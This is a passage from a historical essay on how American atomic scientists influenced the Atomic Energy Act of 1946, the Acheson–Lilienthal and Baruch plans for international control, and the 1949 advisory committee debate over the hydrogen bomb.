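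By the end of October, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In November the federation had 23 delegates in the capital, only six of them aged 35 or older. It had a small office and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

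In January 1946 the Federation's witness told a Senate committee that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported its position. Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists* puts the whole movement at roughly 3,000 people and reports that about 90% of the project's scientists supported the Federation's aims. FAS's *Our History* gives a membership of nearly 2,500 by 1948. Raising money was harder, and from 1946 Einstein chaired a separate committee to do it.

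The scientists telephoned congressmen, wrote for newspapers and published an article in *Life* magazine. They also had help from organisations that represented far more voters than the scientists did, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of labour unions. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Not all of their colleagues agreed. Two hundred people at the California Institute of Technology and nearby institutions, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter supporting the bill.

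The House Military Affairs Committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the security provisions in late October, but the opposition continued. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre. He wanted a joint committee of both houses to study atomic energy. That proposal failed, and Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, obtained a special Senate committee instead and became its chairman.

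The scientists also had an important ally inside the administration. John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, sent Truman an analysis of the bill's faults, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, and in December the bill was so unpopular in the Senate that it never came up for discussion.

Meanwhile, McMahon's committee took physics lessons. Its scientific adviser was Edward Condon, who had briefly been Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, and most of its early witnesses were scientists. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute bill with a full-time civilian commission, milder secrecy rules and equal mention of peaceful and military uses. The bill met every objection the scientists had made to May–Johnson.

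### The spy case and the second fight

Hearings on McMahon's bill began on 22 January 1946. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, complained that the bill provided no formal link between the commission and the armed forces. In a letter to McMahon on 1 February, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 37-38 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. Confidential File* (2023), Truman nevertheless backed a civilian commission. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, endorsed civilian control two weeks later without much enthusiasm.

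On 16 February news broke that Canada had uncovered a spy ring. Drueding reports 22 arrests on charges of passing information to the Soviet Union, some of it about the bomb. Letters to Congress supporting the bill almost stopped. Groves declared that Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had leaked more about the bomb in four weeks than had escaped during the entire war. The scientists' expertise now made them look like a security risk.

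On 12 March Vandenberg proposed a military liaison board with the right to "acquaint itself with all matters before the Commission". Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington to try to change the proposal. He won the support of General Eisenhower, then the Army's Chief of Staff and the country's most popular general, and rewrote the amendment with Vandenberg. The new version confined the board to military applications and made it answer to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Hogness changed the terms of a statute without holding office, but he needed Eisenhower's support to do it.

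The spy case probably did not cause the demand for military liaison, since Forrestal had made it three weeks earlier, but its effect on secrecy is much clearer. In April the committee renamed a section on the "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". Atomic information, which scientists could have shared under the earlier wording unless the commission restricted it, would now be restricted until the commission released it. The Federation's leaders decided to set aside their objections and work to get the bill passed, and the Senate passed it on 1 June.

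The House was more hostile. Representative J. Parnell Thomas publicised allegations of subversion at Oak Ridge, and members added 71 amendments before passing the bill by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July. One amendment would have put two military men on the commission. The scientists then lobbied members of the conference committee reconciling the House and Senate versions. The committee dropped the military members but kept the death penalty for deliberate leaks. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

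### What changed between the first draft and the Act

The table compares McMahon's first draft, as Drueding and Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* describe it, with the text of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

| Subject | First draft, December 1945 | Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Full-time, salaried civilians, responsible to the president | Five full-time members. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
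| Military liaison | No formal body | A committee from the War and Navy Departments, with a right of appeal through either secretary to the president. An officer heads the Division of Military Application |
| Government ownership | The commission alone produces and distributes fissionable material | The commission owns all fissionable material, and all production plants except small research facilities |
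| Information | Basic science circulates freely, with "maximum liberality" for related technical information | "Restricted data" covers weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power, unless the commission approves publication |
| Penalties | No heavier than those of the Espionage Act | For disclosing restricted data: up to death or life imprisonment if the offender meant to injure the United States, and up to ten years if he only had reason to believe that the data would do so |
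| Foreign cooperation | Later international agreements override the law | The same, but with no exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declares that effective international safeguards exist |

Civilian control survived almost intact. The liaison committee could complain, but the president made the final decision. Government ownership also survived, so no private company, however expert, could own the essential material of the new technology. McMahon's bill had always gone further on this point than May–Johnson, which did not require the government to own nuclear materials or plants. The scientists accepted a state monopoly partly because they feared private ones.

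The scientists lost on secrecy. The Act's definition of restricted data covered "all data" on its three subjects, regardless of who produced them, so a professor's own calculation about making plutonium could fall under it. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's comprehensive and rigid controls. Its maximum penalty was harsher than any in the May–Johnson bill, which the scientists had defeated. They did gain some protection. Under May–Johnson, someone could have gone to prison for ten years for breaking a regulation, but the Act's penalties for disclosure applied only to people who intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to expect that result, and only the Attorney General could order a prosecution.

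The ban on exchanging information with other countries was perhaps the strangest outcome for a movement that wanted nations to share knowledge. It applied even to Britain, America's partner in building the bomb. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) later allowed the commission to give other countries some restricted data, under conditions.

### How much the scientists changed

The scientists' best claim to influence is that they stopped the May–Johnson bill. May had planned one day of hearings, the president had asked for speed, and the War Department and the most famous scientists in the country supported the bill. The scientists who opposed it won the extra hearing, and the public argument that followed gave other opponents time to organise. Without them, Congress would quite likely have passed something close to the War Department's draft before the end of 1945. The delay of a few months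 let McMahon write a different bill.

Politicians also had their own reasons for shaping the legislation. Vandenberg wanted Congress to examine the subject properly, and he held up the first bill before trying to give the military more influence in the second. McMahon was ambitious and had found a national issue. Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists had complained that the May–Johnson commission would not answer to the president, which may have helped Truman see that changing it was in his interest. Some parts of the Act had little to do with physicists. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for 90 minutes in the conference committee to save the Senate's restrictive patent rules, according to Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*.

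FAS calls itself "instrumental" in the Act's passage, but Briggle finds the Federation's effect on the process difficult to assess. The scientists arguably did the most to stop the first bill and shared credit for the civilian commission with McMahon, Truman and Snyder. They did little more than limit the damage on secrecy once the spy case broke.

The campaign supports part of the seat-at-the-table argument, since senators listened to the scientists, and asked them to teach the Senate physics, because they had built the bomb. But the successful lobbyists were outsiders. Bush and Conant had privately asked for an all-civilian commission in July 1945. Congress created one a year later, after younger scientists had fought the bill that Bush and Conant were defending. The outsiders could recruit newspapers, unions and women's clubs, while an adviser who did the same would probably have lost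 his position.

It is less certain that civilian control made the weapons safer. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept custody of almost the entire stockpile under Truman because of fears that the military might use the bombs prematurely. Groves had opposed this arrangement. But the safeguard depended on the president, because the Act let him transfer weapons to the armed forces. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military obtained custody of nearly all of them.

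Civilian commissioners also did not always act as the scientists had hoped. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield* that Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, sent AEC chairman David Lilienthal an angry letter in the spring of 1948. Ridenour was angry about the commission's reluctance to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

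### Decline and the attack on Condon

The scientists had entered politics mainly to obtain international control, and the domestic law was a means to that end. By the spring of 1948, negotiations at the United Nations had reached deadlock. The scientists had been able to lobby Congress by attending hearings, visiting members and counting votes, but they had no comparable way to put pressure on the Soviet government, and public support at home was of little use.

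Suspicion of communists did more damage. In the summer of 1946, while the Act was still before Congress, the movement's National Committee for Atomic Information dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied a political motive, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to remove any possible communist influence. The Act, which the movement's scientists had helped to pass, required an FBI investigation of the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who sought access to restricted data. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or in left-wing causes found it increasingly difficult to get the security clearances they needed for their work.

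The best-known target was Condon, McMahon's former adviser, who now directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Thomas, who had raised the alarm about Oak Ridge during the debate on the Act, chaired the full committee. It accused Condon of associating with spies but never proved any wrongdoing. The suspicion followed him for the rest of his career. Other scientists considering public testimony could see that a senior government post had not protected Condon.

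The Federation still had nearly 2,500 members that year, so at first it lost confidence and standing more than members. Its members spent more effort defending colleagues' civil liberties and less demanding a role in policy. The Federation told them in internal memoranda to separate their political opinions from scientific facts. Arthur Compton had urged them to do this in 1945, but they had ignored him. By 1950, lack of money and political trouble had nearly shut down the wider movement. The Federation survived, but at its lowest point, in 1969, its annual budget was about $7,000.

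## Drafting international control: the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

While the younger scientists were lobbying the Senate in early 1946, Oppenheimer was working on a plan for international control. Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had publicly committed themselves to international control in November 1945, so Oppenheimer did not have to persuade the government to seek an agreement. Stalin had agreed in December to a United Nations commission on the subject, but the United States had only a rough plan to offer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which looks to the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies, traces this plan to a memorandum Bush wrote in November 1945. Bush proposed sharing basic science first, then introducing inspections, and finally converting America's bombs to peaceful uses.

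### How Oppenheimer came to draft the plan

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from Congress. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. The committee gave the drafting to a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three were executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. Groves had opposed the board and nearly got his own technical advisers appointed instead.

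Zaidi and Dafoe write that the others working on the plan knew very little about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them and then did most of the drafting. This slightly overstates their ignorance, since Bush, Conant and Groves had run the bomb project and Thomas had been its chief chemical adviser. But Acheson and Lilienthal were new to the subject, and the committee members who understood it did not write the report. The consultants worked on it almost full-time for seven weeks and toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They disagreed so widely at first that they expected only to list options, but they ended up unanimously recommending a single plan.

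The State Department published their work on 28 March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), but people soon called it the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The drafting fits the first steps of the seat-at-the-table argument better than any earlier episode, because Oppenheimer got to write much of the policy when officials needed a physicist. He probably did not invent all of it, however. The plan's central idea was a public corporation that would own and run a whole industry, and Lilienthal already ran something similar in Tennessee.

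### Why inspection was not enough

Peaceful and military atomic programmes share most steps. Under a treaty that banned only bombs, a country could lawfully mine uranium and make plutonium in a power reactor, and only its intentions would distinguish it from a country preparing for war. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that no agency could police such a treaty by inspection alone.

Some of their reasons were technical. Inspectors would have to follow every step from the mine to the bomb and know each plant as well as the people operating it. An agency that did no research would fall behind, and it could hardly look for factories that used processes it did not know about.

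The consultants gave even more weight to the human difficulties. A single plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as check the instruments. They would also have to keep track of where scientists, and perhaps students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They doubted that able scientists would want a career spent looking for other people's bad faith, and expected the job to attract the sort of man who had once joined a prohibition squad. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

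This was a change in American thinking. Bush's plan had relied on inspection, and so had the version Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945. The consultants began with the same idea but abandoned it after studying the technical facts.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking all dangerous atomic work away from countries and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate all the plants that made plutonium or separated uranium-235. It would also research atomic explosives, so that no country could surprise it with a new kind of weapon.

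The Authority would still inspect, but its inspectors' job would be much easier because they would no longer have to decide whether a uranium mine, plutonium reactor or separation plant served a peaceful purpose. If anyone other than the Authority opened one, that would be a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with it. Other countries would therefore have an unambiguous warning well before the violator had a bomb.

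The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and on the belief that rich ores occurred in few places. Thorium could be used too, but only with uranium to start the process. By the 1950s uranium had turned out to be much more abundant than believed, which made control of the mines unworkable, according to the Los Alamos article *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026).

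The consultants also asked what would happen if a country seized the Authority's plants on its territory. They admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized its share, the others could do the same. The last line of defence was therefore deterrence, based on plants rather than bombs. This was awkward for American officials, who would have to help put plutonium plants in countries that had none, probably including the Soviet Union.

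### Safe activities, dangerous activities and denatured fuel

The consultants wanted the Authority to have a monopoly only on dangerous activities. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from that. Countries and companies could do everything else, under licence where necessary.

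| Dangerous: only the Authority | Safe: countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

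Much of the right-hand column depended on denaturing. To denature plutonium or uranium-235, the Authority would mix it with another isotope of the same element, which would spoil it as an explosive but leave it usable as reactor fuel. Isotopes of an element are chemically almost identical, so a country could not separate them by ordinary chemistry. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

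The report warned that a country could remove the denaturant with enough effort, and that new discoveries might make denatured fuel usable in bombs. Readers outside the government could not check its claim about denaturing because the details were secret, and other scientists soon attacked it. Groves then called together twelve experts from the Manhattan Project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to clarify the matter. Their statement, issued on 9 April in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), was more cautious. They wrote that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, or perhaps only months if it already had a secret plant. With some materials, denaturing would make an explosion much weaker but not prevent it. The twelve still expected denaturing to help, but said that it could not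 by itself remove the danger of atomic war.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the reliance on denaturing misguided, and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. The criticism is fair, but the mistake did limited damage to the plan. If denaturing failed, the Authority would have to run power reactors too. The plan could still work, but it would leave much less for countries and private companies to do, so winning support for it would be even harder. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, Oppenheimer's explanation of denaturing baffled the congressmen at one briefing, who said they were sorry there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace.

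### Giving up the monopoly in stages

The United States would give up its advantages gradually. It would first disclose what other countries needed to understand the proposal, then share most of the remaining science with the Authority once it was established. Industrial know-how would follow when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb would come last. Physical control would pass to the Authority in a similar order, starting with raw materials.

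Acheson's committee worried about how much this would help a rival. In its covering letter, it estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country able to build a bomb in five years, and it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast. The Soviet test of August 1949 showed that this doubt was misplaced. The committee also pointed out that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, or on any particular date. All five members, including Groves, signed the letter.

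The step-by-step approach owed a good deal to these officials. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, describes Acheson's committee as insisting on it. The consultants left the timetable to diplomats, reasoning that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked once it was running. This division of labour was sensible for a technical board, but it meant that the most carefully worked-out proposal of the period did not settle how long the Americans would keep their bombs while everyone else opened their territory, which was the question that mattered most to Moscow.

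### Baruch takes over

In March 1946, as the consultants were finishing, Truman appointed Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was a financier who had advised Woodrow Wilson and Roosevelt. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and gave him the power to make policy. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He brought in friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy and rewrote the plan. Truman soon regretted the appointment, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

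The scientists were unhappy about Baruch's changes but had no effective reply. Oppenheimer's knowledge had got him the job of drafting, but it gave him no right to approve changes. Baruch's main changes were about punishment, voting and private business. These subjects required no physics, and a financier could reasonably think his judgement on them was as good as a physicist's.

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June, telling the commission that it had to choose between world peace and world destruction. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with his own plan. The table compares the three proposals, mostly as Zaidi and Dafoe summarise them.

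| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns and runs them, including all mining | The Authority owns or manages the most dangerous. Private industry keeps mining and refining | Countries keep them, and promise not to make or use bombs |
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | All countries sign a ban |
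| American bombs | Given up in the last stages, on a date to be negotiated | Given up only once controls are in place | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Early warning lets other countries respond | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept for atomic matters |

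The veto allowed each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, to block the council's decisions. Baruch did not want a country that violated the treaty to be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought removing the veto would gain nothing, because the only serious sanction against a great power would be war, and the other powers could go to war without the council's permission. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same point publicly in September. But by then Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was vital that he had little room to drop the demand.

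Gromyko's plan reversed the American order by putting disarmament before controls. The United States could not accept this, since it would have had to destroy its bombs before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building any. Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected the United States to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe report the view that the Soviet government proposed the plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

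The commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, with ten members supporting it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The abstentions were understood as a refusal, because the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. Talks continued until November 1949, but the plan had no real chance of adoption after early 1947.

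The consultants had some lasting influence on the American position. The government began 1946 with a plan for inspections and ended the year defending a plan for an international body to own the most dangerous plants. This change would probably not have happened without Oppenheimer and Lilienthal, but no country ever put the proposal into effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects and regulates the nuclear industry but does not own it, so it is closer to the kind of body the consultants had rejected.

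### Was failure inevitable?

Some people blame Baruch for the failure to reach an agreement. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but immediately rejected Baruch's version, which they saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement." In 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he also faulted his own government for relying on United Nations forums without real power instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, much as Bohr had urged in 1944, and for preaching openness while guarding its secrets. Wu also criticises the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed, a criticism that applies to the consultants as well as Baruch.

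Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. One was that an inspection system open enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet atomic plants. Many American officials thought the United States needed atomic weapons to defend Europe and would keep its monopoly for years. Stalin fully committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. The two governments were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran. Better-informed policymaking would probably not have overcome all this. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest circumstances that might have, but these are remote possibilities, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power.

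The Soviet evidence mostly supports them. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces papers from Stalin's personal files, mostly from the last three months of 1946. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which publishes the papers, finds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

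The case against Baruch's terms is also weakened because some of the features that most offended the Soviets were already in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition, but the report had allowed that too. Wallace complained to Truman that Baruch was asking the Soviets to give up their only two bargaining cards at once, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. But the report had also made a survey of raw materials the first task, with a right of access to any region. Baruch's harsher terms made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but even the original plan would have sent foreign geologists across the Soviet Union while the United States kept its stockpile.

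The two explanations differ on what the scientists could have achieved. If Baruch's terms were decisive, the scientists came within one appointment of preventing the nuclear arms race, and a better-connected Oppenheimer might have succeeded. The seat-at-the-table argument would then have a strong example of a small chance at an enormous benefit. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the chance was close to zero however skillfully the scientists acted in Washington, because they had no influence over Stalin. The second view seems much more likely, but it is not certain, because nobody offered the Soviets the original plan. Truman might not have let anyone do so. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, quoted by Summerscales, says that Truman was not really willing to give up the American stockpile and share its secrets.

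### What officials thought of the scientists

Zaidi and Dafoe are fairly optimistic about technical experts. They find that experts have significant power to make policy more effective and more cooperative, but only if they are politically sophisticated. They recommend giving experts a central role in drafting policy, and they advise experts to study politics and find allies, which may do more good than a little extra research.

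Much of their evidence for the second half of the lesson consists of officials' disparaging remarks about scientists. George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, met members of the scientists' movement in August 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens." Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after an October 1945 meeting at which Oppenheimer talked about having blood on his hands. The State Department dismissed Einstein's appeals for world government as naive.

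When Kennan called the scientists innocent, he was partly just disagreeing with them, since he had argued in February 1946 that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist and cooperation futile. Truman's irritation with Oppenheimer may have done more practical harm. Zaidi and Dafoe cite it as one reason Oppenheimer's part in the 1946 policymaking ended with the consultants' report. But the State Department had still put him on the board three months after he met Truman, when it needed a physicist.

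Being right about the technology gave the scientists less influence than one might expect. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, far longer than Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists had estimated. Truman and much of the public believed Groves because he had the most secret information. This included a programme to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which he could not discuss and his critics therefore could not assess. The scientists had given the government its best technical advice on international control, but Groves had more credibility on how urgent it was.

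The scientists also made mistakes. They often reacted to events, such as the spy scare of February 1946 and Baruch's appointment a month later. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 the scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control at home than into analysing the American plans for international control. They were rallying support for McMahon's bill during the same weeks when outside criticism might have improved the consultants' plan.

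With more political skill, the scientists might have gotten a better negotiator than Baruch, or a plan that gave more thought to Soviet fears. But if Zaidi and Dafoe are right about why the effort failed, the scientists probably still would not have gotten a treaty. By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer had given up hope of a treaty, and he went to see Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor at the United Nations, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

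## The standing advisory committee and the hydrogen bomb, 1947 to 1950

When Oppenheimer gave up on a treaty, he was already chairing the AEC's General Advisory Committee (GAC), which gave scientists a permanent place in law that they had lacked during the war. The Atomic Energy Act had created the committee, and the president appointed its nine civilian members to advise on scientific and technical matters. It first met on 3 and 4 January 1947, according to Hewlett and Duncan.

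Conant, Fermi, Rabi and Seaborg were members, as was Cyril Smith, who had led the metallurgists at Los Alamos. By 1949 the other members were Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology; Oliver Buckley, who ran Bell Telephone Laboratories; and Hartley Rowe, an industrial engineer.

### How the committee worked

The AEC's chairman usually sent the GAC questions by letter. The committee's secretary, John Manley, who was also an associate director at Los Alamos, collected the background papers. The members questioned officials and outside scientists in private, talked to the commissioners, and sent the chairman a written report. Other departments sent their questions through the AEC. When Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked about the United Nations control plan in April 1950, Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, answered after both the commission and the GAC had studied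 the question. The members needed security clearances for this work, and the commission could withdraw those clearances.

The AEC took much of the committee's early advice, a good deal of which was about making more and better bombs. The committee urged the AEC to rebuild Los Alamos, which had lost many of its best people in 1945 and 1946, and supported the 1948 Pacific tests of new bomb designs. It also persuaded the AEC to concentrate reactor development at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. The reactor decision is better evidence of the committee's influence than the weapons decisions, because generals and senators wanted better bombs regardless of the committee's advice.

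Some of the GAC's advice was unwelcome. Lilienthal, now the AEC's chairman, hoped for cheap nuclear electricity, but the committee told him that nuclear power would be of no benefit for twenty or thirty years, which turned out to be about right. R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, recalled the advice in Johnson's *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990).

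### The campaign for the Super

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly. The AEC's immediate response was to build more plants for fission bombs. Lewis Strauss, a financier and one of the five commissioners, thought this far too timid. On 5 October he sent his colleagues a memorandum urging a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super.

In the Super, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. The designers expected to need some tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that fuses more easily, to ignite the deuterium. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion bigger, with no theoretical limit. The weapon under discussion would have 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The second range is smaller because the area of blast damage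 grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy.

Strauss did not wait for his colleagues. He had lunch with Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers then found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Hewlett and Duncan report that Truman was interested at once and wanted Strauss to force the question up to the White House quickly.

Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez had meanwhile reached the same view. They flew to Los Alamos on 7 October to see Teller, who suggested they could help most by pressing for a reactor to make tritium. On 10 October they had lunch with McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. Lawrence also asked Nichols, the Manhattan Project's former chief engineer, to help persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to declare a military requirement for the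 weapon.

Lilienthal found the two physicists' enthusiasm distasteful and asked Oppenheimer to call a special meeting of the GAC. Oppenheimer was undecided. On 21 October he wrote to Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart". He thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the Super, but he was worried that Congress and the military had seized on it as the way to save the country.

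### The meeting of 29 and 30 October

Sumner Pike, standing in for Lilienthal, asked the GAC what the AEC should do for the common defence and whether the United States would use a Super if it could build one. Critics later accused the GAC of straying from science into politics and morals. The Act did confine it to scientific and technical matters, but Pike had asked a question about use that nobody could answer with physics.

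The members began with an informal session on Friday 28 October, hearing Kennan on the Soviet Union and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber on weapons. Serber had come to speak for Lawrence, but he spoke only about the proposed reactor because he was already convinced that the Super, as then conceived, would never work. On Saturday they met the military leaders. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told them that the Super's main advantage would be psychological. Teller did not appear, and the committee reached its decision without hearing from anyone who really believed in the weapon.

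The General Advisory Committee (1949) sent Lilienthal its report on 30 October. The first part recommended studying ways to increase the production of fissionable material, intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and starting a new reactor. Provided that tests in 1951 went well, it also strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb that would use a little tritium to increase its power.

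The committee unanimously agreed that it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort to develop the Super. Its technical reasons were that nobody knew whether the deuterium would ignite, calculation could not settle the question, and many full tests might be needed. Even so, it gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The members disagreed about what the government should promise and wrote two annexes.

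| | Majority annex | Minority annex |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley, Oppenheimer | Fermi, Rabi |
| Proposed commitment | Unconditional: a super bomb "should never be produced" | The president calls it wrong to start such a programme and invites other countries to pledge not to build the weapon |
| Moral objection | It might become "a weapon of genocide" | It is "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
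| If the Soviet Union builds one | An American programme would not have deterred it, and atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals | Other countries would probably detect a test, and atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation |

Fermi and Rabi used the harsher moral language but proposed the more flexible policy. They did not say what should happen if the Soviet Union refused the pledge, but Hewlett and Duncan presume they would have reluctantly supported going ahead with the bomb.

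The minority's proposal also avoided the problem of inspection that had occupied Oppenheimer in 1946. The Super, unlike fissionable material, had no known peaceful use, and nobody could develop it without a test explosion, which other countries could probably detect from abroad. The United States could therefore have offered a pledge without asking to send inspectors into the Soviet Union. But a country that secretly broke the pledge would have a lead of several years by the time of its first test.

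The recommendation was unanimous only among the eight members present. Seaborg, who was in Sweden, had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear some good arguments before he could recommend against the programme, and it is unclear whether Oppenheimer told the others. The unanimous recommendation was also narrower than the majority's position. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded under questioning in 1954 that the majority annex had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

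### The commissioners divide

The commissioners were also divided, three to two, as they told Truman in a memorandum of 9 November (Lilienthal 1949, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Lilienthal, Pike and Henry Smyth, the only physicist among them, recommended against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean, a lawyer, wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control and, if that failed, to build the bomb with the Defense Department's agreement.

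All five accepted several technical points that weakened the military case for the Super. Building it might not let American forces destroy a much larger area by 1956 than they could if the same effort went into fission bombs. A ship could also carry a much larger weapon than an aircraft, so the United States, with its ports and coastal cities, might be more vulnerable to the Super than the Soviet Union.

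Smyth made the best tactical argument for restraint, that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. But Smyth also wanted an early review if new negotiations failed, so the majority was less solid than it appeared from the count. Lilienthal was tired and had submitted his resignation two days before he delivered the memorandum.

### Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs

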